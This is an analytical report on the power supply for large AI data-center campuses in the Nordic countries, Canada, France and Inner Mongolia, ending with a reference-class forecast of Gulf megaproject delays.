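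Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia imply about 3 kW for each Vera Rubin chip, so Microsoft's 30,000 chips would draw roughly 90 MW and almost fill the three buildings. This is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Microsoft is building a campus of more than 2 GW in Wisconsin, so it has little reason to train its largest models in Narvik. It seems more likely to use the site to serve European customers, whom Nscale also emphasized in its launch statement.

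Nscale plans to build its largest campus in the United States. *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) describes a site in West Virginia with its own gas power station, which the company wants to start operating in late 2027. The site could become the largest AI data center in the country. Nscale has close Norwegian ties and a finished grid agreement in Narvik but still prefers American gas for its biggest project, so northern hydropower probably can't supply that much power at one site soon.

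### Norway's queue for grid capacity

Nscale also wants to build a data center of up to 1 GW in Norway, at Hemnes in the Helgeland district, south of Narvik. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that this can happen only if someone drops out of an already full queue. Fenstad adds that Nscale has applied for 140 MW for another site.

In a normal year, northern Norway probably produces 5 to 10 terawatt-hours more electricity than it uses, an average surplus of 0.6 to 1.1 GW. The Narvik campus would take around half of that if it grew to 520 MW. A gigawatt of demand at Hemnes would then exceed the remaining surplus, even before allowing for dry years or other industry.

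Norwegian law has traditionally required grid companies to connect any customer who asks, as long as the grid can carry the load. If it can't, the company must plan an upgrade. Large projects apply to Statnett, the state-owned operator of the national grid, often through a local grid company. The applicant must show that its project is mature enough, for example by having land, a realistic schedule and funding. It can then reserve capacity, but may lose the reservation if the project stalls. A customer who can't wait may accept a connection that the operator can interrupt when the grid is strained.

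These rules favour applicants who are ready early, regardless of whether a data center is more useful than a battery factory. Norwegian politicians have discussed ranking projects by their value to society, which would probably put data centers behind defence and manufacturing. In 2025 the government said it planned to temporarily ban new data centers that use the most power-intensive kind of cryptocurrency mining, to keep the power and grid capacity for other purposes.

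The Norwegian system helps developers because no minister has to approve the project. But it is hard to predict when a place will open up, because that depends on other companies' projects failing. Some of the queue is surely speculative, as it is in Texas, so Nscale could still get a large part of its gigawatt. It would then have to build the campus and quite possibly wait for new lines, so a full gigawatt at Hemnes by 2030 looks unlikely.

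### Sweden, Finland and Iceland

Northern Sweden is the only one of these regions with a surplus of several gigawatts. Its hydropower plants and wind farms produce about 50 terawatt-hours a year more than local customers use, or almost 6 GW on average. Most of that goes south to the cities and factories around Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö, which would need electricity from other power stations if a campus in the north used it. Companies planning steelworks that would make hydrogen with electricity have also claimed a lot of the northern grid's capacity.

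The low wholesale price is also somewhat misleading, because Sweden ended its reduced electricity tax for data centers in 2023 and the full tax can be as large as the northern wholesale price. Meta has run a large data center in Luleå since 2013, but it built the site for its social networks. The largest AI campus proposed in Sweden is in Strängnäs, near Stockholm, where Brookfield announced plans in 2025 for up to 750 MW. This suggests that a site near the capital and its fibre links can be worth more to an investor than cheap power in the north.

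Finland has a cold climate and a strong grid, but hydropower supplies only about a fifth of its electricity. Nuclear plants supply about twice as much, and wind supplies most of the rest. A large Finnish campus would therefore depend on nuclear and wind power, with Nordic hydropower helping to make up the shortfall when the wind drops. Nebius, which signed up for as much as 50 MW at Neom, has been expanding its site in Mäntsälä, in southern Finland, to 75 MW.

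Iceland has the tightest limit on power supply. It generates only about 20 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.3 GW on average, from hydropower and geothermal wells, and aluminium smelters use around two-thirds of that. Iceland also has no cable to another country, so it can't import power in a dry year. In the winter of 2021–22, the state power company Landsvirkjun cut supplies to smelters, data centers and fishmeal factories because reservoirs were low. To host 1 GW of IT power, Iceland would have to close most of its smelters or increase its generation by about half.

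### How Quebec decides who gets power

Quebec has one of the world's largest hydropower systems and once tried hard to attract data centers. A 2019 study by the consultancy KPMG describes special low rates and help for developers. The study is included in *Complément de réponse à la question 2.3.1* (2026), from the province's state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec. In 2019, the utility thought data centers might need 1,000 MW within a decade.

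By April 2026 Quebec had 80 data centers, which together drew about 200 MW at peak, according to Hydro-Québec's *Demande d'accès à l'information DAI-2026-0245* (2026). *Les centres de données veulent l'équivalent en électricité de 2 millions* (Niquet, 2026) quotes a Radio-Canada report that data center companies have asked the government for another 2,500 MW, half of all the power that large projects have requested.

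The government chooses among these requests. Under a February 2023 law, Hydro-Québec needs the government's approval to connect any project that requires more than 5 MW. The Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie judges each project on whether the grid can serve it, what it adds to the economy and the region, how it affects the environment and society, and whether it fits government policy.

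*Balisage des tarifs pour centre de données* (2026), a report by the consultancy Dunsky for Hydro-Québec, finds that data centers won one of the 11 approvals under these criteria in 2023 and none of the 11 in 2024. Dunsky links this to their small economic benefits, particularly in jobs. KPMG had estimated that a 100 MW data center would support 126 direct jobs. One Quebec official told The Logic that the province didn't have enough power for cloud data centers, though it would welcome a supercomputer for local companies.

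Quebec's government became more open to data centers in October 2025, when its economic strategy raised the possibility of new allotments of electricity. Hydro-Québec also raised its forecast of data centers' peak demand in 2035 from 664 to 1,102 MW. Dunsky cites media reports that developers had told the government they would pay more than other large customers.

Hydro-Québec wants to charge data centers above 5 MW an average of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, with a five-year transition for existing customers. Large industrial customers now pay an average of 6.82 cents, while new supply costs about 12 cents, according to Noovo Info's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres* (2026). The utility argues that without the higher rate, households would have to pay part of the cost of the new supply.

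The higher price probably won't deter AI companies. A campus with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 would use at most 10.5 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase would cost it:

10.5 billion kWh × 6.18 cents ≈ CAN$650 million a year

That is only a little over 1% of what Colossus 2 cost to build. Dunsky's Alexis Renaud-Bezot told the regulator that developers now care more about getting power than about its price. Google disputes the comparison with other markets and has asked the regulator to reject the new rate.

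The courts have also limited the government's role in setting the price. MTL Blog's *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge struck down two government decrees supporting the increases for data centers and cryptocurrency miners. She ruled that the government may tell the regulator its concerns but can't impose an outcome. She rejected the companies' claim that the government had acted in bad faith, and accepted that the province's energy supply was getting tighter. The regulator's hearings continue in December. The ruling doesn't affect the government's power to approve or refuse projects above 5 MW, which matters much more for a large campus.

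Developers have looked for ways around the process. The environmental group RNCREQ (2026) asked Hydro-Québec whether the new rate would encourage companies to build several 4.9 MW data centers instead of one larger one. This might work for ordinary computing, but it would be very awkward for a training campus. *Fast track* (Beaulieu-Kratchanov, 2026) reports that the mayor's office in Sherbrooke tried to persuade a provincial minister to let a very large data center skip steps. The city has a financial interest because it resells electricity. *Le Sherbrooke playbook* (Beaulieu-Kratchanov, 2026) reports that electricity sales to the company behind the project brought the city CAN$12.7 million the year before.

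### The largest site Quebec could supply

To estimate the largest possible site in a region, take its uncommitted firm power, subtract the loads that will be served first, and divide by the PUE. For Quebec, Hydro-Québec (2026) gives the balance for the winter of 2025–26. On top of the large block of cheap power reserved for Quebec customers, it needed 7,545 MW and had 7,547 MW:

7,547 MW − 7,545 MW = 2 MW

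So there was no spare power for a campus, even before counting the queue. The balance already relied on about 3.3 GW from customers who agreed to use less at peak times, cryptocurrency miners who were required to, and small voltage reductions.

The forecast for 2035 leaves more room. If data centers reach 1,102 MW and existing ones keep using about 200 MW, new ones will get about 900 MW. Suppose that three projects of 100 MW each come first, and use Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies:

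(900 MW − 300 MW) ÷ 1.2 = 500 MW of IT power

A campus of that size would have been among the largest in the world in early 2025, but by 2035 it will be small. If the growth is even, only about 400 MW of the 900 MW will be available by the end of 2030. A single site that received all 400 MW could have about 330 MW of IT power.

The government could decide to give data centers more power than Hydro-Québec expects. A campus could also make itself easier to serve by shutting down in the coldest hours of winter, but Quebec is short of water as well as turbines. Hydro-Québec's *Respect du critère de fiabilité en énergie d'un écart-type* shows that if demand were somewhat higher than forecast, the utility would have to buy 4.2 terawatt-hours on short-term markets to balance supply and demand over the year. The 500 MW site in the example would use up to 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. The Logic (2026)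 reports that Hydro-Québec expects its surplus to end in 2027 and that low water levels threaten the output of existing dams.

More hydropower is coming, but slowly. In August 2026 Hydro-Québec reached an agreement with Newfoundland and Labrador that secures 6,915 MW, according to Energy Global's *Hydro-Québec secures Québec's energy future*. Much of this comes from the Churchill Falls station, which has supplied Quebec since the 1970s. The new dam at Gull Island won't help a campus planned to open by 2030.

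### British Columbia and Manitoba

Canada's other large hydropower provinces have had similar trouble. TD Economics reports that when Quebec and British Columbia offered power to large users, data-center companies quickly took all of it and the provinces ended the programmes. In October 2025, British Columbia announced a system in which AI projects compete for 300 MW every two years and other data centers for 100 MW. An AI campus that won all 300 MW would have only about 250 MW for IT equipment at a PUE of 1.2.

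According to *Perspectives en énergie* (2026), British Columbia's utility, BC Hydro, has asked for projects that can add 5,000 gigawatt-hours a year by October 2033. That averages 570 MW, to be shared among all new customers in the province. The telecommunications company Bell has planned 500 MW of AI data centers there, but it would divide them among six sites, starting with one of 7 MW.

Manitoba stopped connecting new cryptocurrency miners in 2022, after miners had inquired about connecting 4,600 MW, more than half of the province's generating capacity. The province would have to turn away most other customers to host a gigawatt campus. Developers who want that much power in western Canada have mostly looked to Alberta, where they plan to burn gas.

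### What cold air saves

Data centers in cold places can cool their equipment with outside air for most of the year, so their chillers run less or aren't needed. Meta has reported an annual PUE of about 1.07 at Luleå, and Google about 1.1 at its site in Hamina, Finland, which uses seawater. A campus with 1 GW of IT power draws 100 MW less at a PUE of 1.1 than at 1.2, and 300 MW less than at 1.4. If new desert sites achieve their target of 1.18, the difference will shrink to 80 MW.

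Using 100 MW less for a year would save about $80 million at Quebec's proposed rate, which is very little for a campus that costs more than $30 billion. The saving matters more where power is scarce, because the campus can use the saved power to run more chips. Cold air will probably become less of an advantage as liquid-cooled servers spread.

Unlike the Gulf grids, Quebec's grid is under the most strain on very cold winter days, when a campus needs the least cooling. If the PUE at those times is 1.1 rather than 1.2, the 600 MW in the worked example would support about 545 MW of IT power instead of 500 MW.

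### Local objections

The most common objection is that data centers will raise electricity prices for everyone else. This objection is especially strong in northern Norway, where prices are low because local power has few other buyers, so each large new customer tends to push prices up. Hydro-Québec responds to the objection by charging data centers the full cost of new supply. That protects households from the direct cost, but it wouldn't help if a large campus used up power that other industries wanted.

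People also object to how governments and companies make these decisions. Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025) describes an extraordinary meeting of Narvik's 40 councillors, who knew beforehand only that it concerned an industrial project. They had to sign confidentiality agreements and hand back their papers afterwards. Supporters point to jobs and orders for local companies. Jan Jahren, who runs Hent's parent company, told Fenstad that the Narvik project would also bring skills to the region, though his company profits from building it. If KPMG's estimate for Quebec also holds in Norway, the first 100 MW would support about 130 permanent jobs at the site, a noticeable number in a small town but a small one for so much electricity.

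The Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Finland, are concerned about losing pasture. Many of them herd reindeer, which need large connected areas to graze. A campus covers only a few square kilometres, but the wind farms and power lines that supply it can disturb a much larger area. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the permits for two wind farms at Fosen, in central Norway, violated the herders' right to practise their culture. The turbines kept running, and the herders later accepted settlements that included money and a promise of additional winter pasture.

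The Fosen ruling makes it riskier to plan a northern campus around new wind farms, because a court may find years later that the permits were invalid. Developers can reduce the risk by reaching an agreement with the herders before they build. British Columbia goes further by requiring that Indigenous groups own at least 25% of each project in its current round of electricity purchases. Ownership gives the groups a share of the income and a say in the plans, but negotiating it can take time, and a company in a hurry to train its next model may not want to wait.

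## France, Alberta and Inner Mongolia

France has spare nuclear output, Alberta invites data center developers to build their own gas plants, and Inner Mongolia has coal, wind and a government that can direct companies to build there. Of the three, only Inner Mongolia has a large AI campus in operation, and that campus is short of good chips. The leading campuses in France and Alberta should open around 2028 and will take until 2030 or later to reach a gigawatt.

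### France prepares the site first

French nuclear plants produce about two-thirds of the country's electricity. In 2024 France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, which averages out to:

89 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10 GW

France's electricity surplus would supply about seven campuses with 1 GW of IT power each, at a PUE of 1.4. The surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings, because many French homes use electric heating, and it can disappear. In 2022, when many reactors were closed for repairs, France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over 40 years. But winter demand peaks at more than 80 GW, so one 1.4 GW campus would add less than 2% to that peak.

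Sites where the grid can deliver that much power soon are harder to find. In February 2025 the government published a list of 35 possible data-center sites, and the grid operator RTE announced a "fast track" for connecting large users. The fast track covers only a few sites suited to very large loads, according to RTE (2026). The state therefore does some of the work before a customer arrives, whereas an American developer usually proposes a site and then waits for a study.

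RTE signed its first fast-track contract in January 2026, for a campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris. RTE promised 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. The connection could eventually grow to 1,400 MW, but that step has no date. At a PUE of 1.4, the three steps would support about 170, 500 and 1,000 MW of IT power.

The campus belongs to Campus AI, a joint venture of MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company that is also a partner in the UAE's campus), the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and Nvidia. Economy Middle East's *MGX to build Europe’s largest AI Campus in France* reports that the partners announced a 1.4 GW campus in May 2025, with construction to start in the second half of 2026 and operations by 2028. That figure matches the grid connection, so it is probably facility power. If so, the finished campus would have about as much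 IT power as Stargate UAE.

The project is at an early stage. The construction group Eiffage has won a contract for a substation, and the plans allow for up to 12 buildings, according to World Construction Network. If work on the first building started in late 2026 and took 18 months, as Khazna's did in Abu Dhabi, the building would be ready in spring 2028, a few months after the first 240 MW became available. The campus could draw no more than 240 MW until RTE provided the second step of the grid connection, which might not come until late 2029.

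RCR Wireless News' *AI campus initiative unites MGX, Nvidia and French partners* puts the cost at €8.5 billion. For 1.4 GW, that is about €6 million per megawatt, far too little to include the chips. The UAE has said it could invest up to €50 billion in French data centers, according to *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia Create JV for French AI Campus* (Che, 2025). In June 2026 the partners raised their goal to 3 GW across France and were about to choose a second site (Gulf Today, 2026). The extra capacity would not enlarge the Fouju campus.

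Fouju will also need customers other than Mistral. Nvidia reports that Mistral has 18,000 GB200 chips running, is building a 44 MW data center south of Paris, and wants 200 MW across Europe by 2027. Even if Mistral put all 200 MW at Fouju, it would use only a fifth of the finished campus.

Two other gigawatt plans date from February 2025. Fluidstack, a British cloud company, signed a memorandum with the French government for a 1 GW campus that was supposed to start operating in 2026. Brookfield promised €20 billion for French AI infrastructure, including a site of up to 1 GW near Cambrai, in the north. Neither had a fast-track contract before January 2026, since Fouju's was the first.

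### Alberta's limit on grid connections

Private companies own most of Alberta's power stations, so the province can't order a new one as Abu Dhabi can. Instead, it gives data centers priority for grid access if they bring new power generation.

In June 2025 the grid operator, the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), capped new large loads at a total of 1,200 MW until it had written permanent rules. By AESO's count, developers were then requesting more than 16 GW for 29 projects. AESO's *Large Load Projects* shows that the whole allowance went to two projects: 970 MW to the Greenlight project north of Edmonton, where Meta is now building, and 230 MW to a data center at Keephills. Requests had risen to about 19.6 GW by July 2026, according to the Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?* The province's record demand is about 12.8 GW.

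Under an Alberta regulation from June 2026, a data center that draws 75 MW or more gets priority if it is "tethered" to new generation or storage that can reliably cover its maximum demand. *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plant can be anywhere on the grid, but AESO normally won't serve the data center until the plant has its own connection. If the plant is late or falls through, AESO can delay or cancel the data center too. The regulation allows any kind of generator, but AESO's draft rules allow only gas for now.

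New campuses in Alberta depend on gas turbines, and the wait for those now lasts until about 2031. One way to open sooner is to use spare output from an existing plant, if AESO declares the plant underutilized. Another is to use the grid temporarily while the new plant is being built. *Alberta to free up a huge amount of power* (Potkins, 2026) reported that draft rules would release 1.6 GW for this. But these customers would have to cut their use whenever the grid needed the power, which would suit a training run badly. The rules were still under consultation in September, according to AESO's *Phase 2A* (2026).

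The province has also been closing loopholes. Kennedy and colleagues note a rise in applications just under 75 MW, so AESO can now treat neighbouring data centers as one. It also plans to extend the generation requirement to data centers on local grids and expects to submit those rules in January 2027 (Calgary Dispatch, *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids*, 2026). *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill* (MacPherson, 2026) describes a law that received royal assent on 3 December and moves approvals from municipalities to the province, which could help a large project that faces local opposition. The province has also proposed keeping data centers 600 metres from homes and limiting their use of farmland, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*, 2026).

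### Meta's campus and Wonder Valley

Meta announced its 1 GW campus in July 2026, and *Meta to build C$13bn data centre in Canada* (Quirke, 2026) reports that contractors have broken ground. The campus will be Meta's largest data center outside the United States, according to *Meta to build $13B data centre north of Edmonton* (Krugel, 2026).

The provincial government presents the project as a success for its "bring your own power" policy, but the campus will open on grid power. Meta expects it to be online by mid-2028 to mid-2029, while the 932 MW Greenlight gas plant next door needs until about 2030, according to The Canadian Press' *Meta data centre in Alberta to start up* (2026). At a PUE of 1.2, the grid allocation alone would support:

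970 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 810 MW of IT power

Meta still has to buy the electricity. Its one announced contract, with the generator Capital Power, supplies 250 MW from the second half of 2028, enough for about 210 MW of IT power. Meta can sign more contracts, and AESO has judged that the grid can serve the full allocation. If Meta finishes the buildings on time, it could have several hundred megawatts running before the gas plant opens.

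Proctor (2026), in *New Gas-Fired Power Plant in Alberta Will Serve Data Center Development*, gives the Greenlight plant's cost as $3.2 billion, or about $3.4 billion per gigawatt. Taweelah C in Abu Dhabi costs only about $0.8 billion per gigawatt. Even so, the Greenlight plant would cost less than a tenth as much as Colossus 2.

Alberta's largest proposal is much less advanced. The investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a CAN$70 billion campus near Grande Prairie, in December 2024. *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) lists its capacity as 7.5 GW, while *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) lists 9 GW. If a 7.5 GW campus ran entirely on its own gas plants, it would need 10 to 13 GW of installed generation to meet the IEA's reserve margin of 30 to 70%. That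 is roughly the whole province's peak demand.

Wonder Valley had no announced tenant in October 2026, and the local planning department had received no permit applications, according to a Verge report quoted in *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought* (Heer, 2026). The head of O'Leary's company told The Verge that big cloud companies want a way to open their first buildings by mid-2028, a date Wonder Valley looks very unlikely to meet.

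The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has also filed three court challenges, over the project's water licence, the province's decision to exempt the project from an environmental impact assessment, and a consultation that gave the Nation 15 working days to respond to the plans. A court is due to hear the water licence case in December.

### Inner Mongolia's power and its chips

China's central government has steered data centers towards Inner Mongolia for years, under a plan to do more of the country's computing in the energy-rich west. In 2023 it backed a cluster at Horinger, near the regional capital, and the region's data centers now get about 85% of their electricity from green sources, according to China Daily (2025). Companies plan nearly 90 data centers in another city, Ulanqab, where the energy company Envision connects wind farms and batteries directly to its campus, according to China Money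 Network's *China’s Data Center Boom* (2026). China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision finished what the company calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility there this summer.

The region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. If this total counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually do, it equals about 370,000 H100-equivalents, or only about a quarter of the computing at Colossus 2.

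*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, begins by estimating the power capacity of one of the region's largest sites. Satellite images showed three zones of nearly identical buildings, but those in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

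The researchers then looked for signs that each building was running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear if the blades are moving when the satellite takes the picture. Three of the four buildings were operating, and Cottier and Bye expect the last to start in December.

To estimate the number of chips, they assumed that each building held whatever Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, so the newer chips provide:

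105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The 910Bs bring the total to 81,000, or 7% of the computing at Colossus 2. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but the top of the range is still only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The images don't show what is in the racks, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about chip sales and how full the buildings are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use, which is why it lists only 170 MW as operational.

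Weaker chips explain only part of the gap. Colossus 2, at the 946 MW that Epoch AI then gave it, had 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger, and each megawatt there provided about 2.5 times as much computing:

5.6 × 2.5 = 14 times the computing

With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger would still have had only 18% of its computing.

But Huawei couldn't easily close the gap by adding more buildings, because it doesn't have enough chips to fill them. It had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, they would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger already uses about 11% of those 910C chips.

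The shortage will probably last. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has access this year to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) as Huawei. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei. Huawei's output in 2028 would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's.

Horinger's computing per megawatt may fall. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt, down from 480 now. American sites will have moved to much more efficient chips by then, and Hyperion alone could have 26 times as much computing as Horinger.

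Other campuses in the region are growing faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts that site at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents now, and projects 700 MW and 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is building a gigawatt-scale site and plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips, but it currently intends to use them to serve users rather than for training, according to TechNode (2026). If each chip draws as much power as Epoch AI assumes for the same model at Horinger, 160,000 of them would use less than 300 MW.

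### Which constraint binds first

| Place | Leading campus | IT power now | IT power ahead | What limits it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | Fouju | None | About 170 MW in 2028, 500 MW by the end of 2029 | Construction, then the grid connection |
| Alberta | Meta, Sturgeon County | None | Up to 810 MW on grid power, more from about 2030 | Construction, then new gas generation |
| Inner Mongolia | VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 700 MW in late 2027 | Chips |

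Inner Mongolia is ahead on power, but its building record is mixed. Each building at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, longer than Colossus 2 took for its first 946 MW. One was nearly complete in February 2025 but didn't start operating until May 2026, so fitting it out took longer than building the shell.

For a developer that can buy Nvidia's chips, Alberta probably offers the largest single site of the three before 2030. But Meta has already taken most of the grid power that made this possible, so the next company will have to supply its own gas plant or accept power interruptions. France is more promising for a second or third campus, because its nuclear plants already exist and its limits are mostly local. Neither seems likely to overtake the United States by 2028. Meta plans 1,632 MW at Hyperion in Louisiana by then, about twice what its Alberta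 campus could run on grid power.

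## What Gulf megaprojects say about AI campus timelines

Gulf governments usually finish their power plants at full size, sometimes years late, but most of their new cities have stayed far smaller than promised. The first gigawatt of the UAE's campus is more like the power plants, and it will probably open in 2029, some months after its sponsors' target. The other 4 GW look more like the cities, because they have land and a plan but no announced tenants.

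### Forecasting from a reference class

Planners usually estimate how long a project will take by adding up the time for each task. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the inside view, and he and Amos Tversky found that it makes even experts too optimistic. The outside view starts with how long similar projects took and considers the project's details afterward.

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar who has collected data on large projects since the 1990s, explains how to turn the outside view into a method called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one, then works out how many were on time, slightly late or very late. The forecaster starts with the typical result and adjusts it for the new project only if there is a good reason.

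Kahneman once worked on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert about similar groups, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

Flyvbjerg gives two reasons why official dates tend to be too early: optimism bias, which is an honest mistake, and strategic misrepresentation, in which sponsors knowingly promise too much to win approval or money. The method helps with both because it adjusts a promised date based on how earlier promises turned out.

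### Solar farms, nuclear plants and data centers

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the time of the investment decision, after removing inflation. The table shows nine of the paper's 23 project types.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
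| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Some of these samples are small. The 2% for solar is a single farm out of 41.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the pattern by modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, so its builders get a lot of practice. A nuclear plant is mostly custom work. The researchers also fitted a curve to the projects that went over budget, in which the chance that the final cost exceeds x times the estimate is proportional to:

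x^(−α)

They found that α was 2.63 for solar, wind, transmission and pipelines together, and 0.97 for everything else. Doubling x therefore makes an overrun that large about one-sixth as likely in the first group and about half as likely in the second. When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so a few extreme overruns can dominate the total.

The comparison between the two groups is less convincing than it looks. The researchers had no independent measure of modularity, and the four types they classed as fully modular are the four with the smallest overruns. Groups chosen that way would differ in overruns whatever the cause. The differences between individual project types don't depend on this grouping, though, and the gap between solar and nuclear is very large.

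Schedules show a similar gap. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* describes Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu's study of 662 energy projects, in which nuclear plants ran 64% over schedule and solar projects finished nearly on time. The average project was almost two years late, according to Hurley's summary of the study for Boston University. Sovacool and Ryu also found that cost overruns grew sharply for projects above 1,561 MW. That might worry a government planning 7 GW of supply for one campus, but many of the largest projects are probably nuclear plants and dams, so the cause may be the type of project rather than its size.

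Neither dataset has a category for data centers. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) groups server farms with wind and solar farms, because an owner can add identical blocks and use each one as soon as it is ready. But data centers seem to run later than solar farms. Atif Ansar, who teaches at Oxford, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine out of ten are late and that the average delay is 34%. At that rate, a project planned for two years would take about 2.7. Ansar gave no sample size, and his company sells software for keeping projects on schedule.

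Other counts suggest fewer projects are late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports delays at just over a quarter of the 110 data centers due in 2025. A satellite analysis in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* found signs of delay at about 40% of sites, with some major American projects likely to be more than three months late.

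*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate, that builders delivered only 38 to 70% of the expected capacity, depending on the market. Some of that shortfall comes from the method. The 38%, for Asia-Pacific, compares what opened in 2024 with the yearly average of a forecast that runs to 2030. If construction is speeding up, the first year should fall below that average. The 52% for Europe's five main markets compares nine months of openings with a forecast for the whole year.

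The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks such counts also include many projects that nobody should have expected on time. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that their forecast of the datacenter capacity the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and so has a reason to defend it, but its examples are specific, and many involve inexperienced developers. One promised the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus in four months and needed ten or eleven, which is still very fast.

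Large American campuses can also fall behind schedule. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Stargate New Mexico to have no power until 2029 because its gas pipeline lacked approval. Epoch AI's November ranking still lists 2028 as the completion date for the whole site. If SemiAnalysis is right, a late Gulf campus would fall less far behind its American rivals than the planned dates imply.

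### Promised and actual dates in the Gulf

The promised dates below are early public targets for the whole project. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the investment decision, which usually comes later, so they look smaller.

| Project | Promise | Result or latest status | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuweihat S3 gas plant, Abu Dhabi | 1.6 GW in 2014 | Full size in 2014 | Months at most |
| Noor Abu Dhabi solar plant | 1.2 GW in 2019 | Full size in 2019 | None |
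| Al Dhafra PV2 solar plant, Abu Dhabi | 2 GW in 2022 | Full size, inaugurated in November 2023 | About 1 year |
| Taweelah desalination plant, Abu Dhabi | 0.9 million m³ a day in late 2022 | Full size by early 2024 | Up to about 1 year |
| Barakah reactors, Abu Dhabi | 5.6 GW from 2017 to 2020 | Full size, opened from 2021 to 2024 | About 4 years |
| Neom hydrogen plant | 600 tonnes a day in 2025 | Mostly built, first output expected in 2027 | About 2 years |
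| Jeddah Tower | Over 1,000 metres in 2018 | About 80 floors in early 2026, due in 2028 | About 10 years |
| Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | About 50,000 residents in 2016 | About 15,000 people living or working there | Over 10 years |
| King Abdullah Economic City | 2 million residents around 2020 | About 7,000 residents in 2018 | No realistic date |
| The Line, Neom | Over 1 million residents in 2030 | Work suspended in 2025 | No realistic date |

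Barakah was the UAE's first nuclear plant. Power Technology reports that South Korea won the $20 billion contract in December 2009. The plan was to have all four reactors running by the end of 2020, but the last one entered service in September 2024. Counting from the contract:

14.7 years ÷ 11 years ≈ 1.34

Barakah therefore took 34% longer than planned, about half the average overrun for nuclear plants.

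Much of the delay came after the builders had finished. They declared Barakah's first reactor complete in 2018, but the operator loaded its fuel only in early 2020, about two and a half years after the original date, according to the encyclopedia article *Barakah nuclear power plant*. The regulator had identified 400 points to correct, some about management and organisation. The operator learned from this. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Unit 4 of Abu Dhabi's Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant begins commercial operations* quotes an official as saying the last stage, from readiness to commercial operation, went 40% faster for the fourth reactor than for the first.

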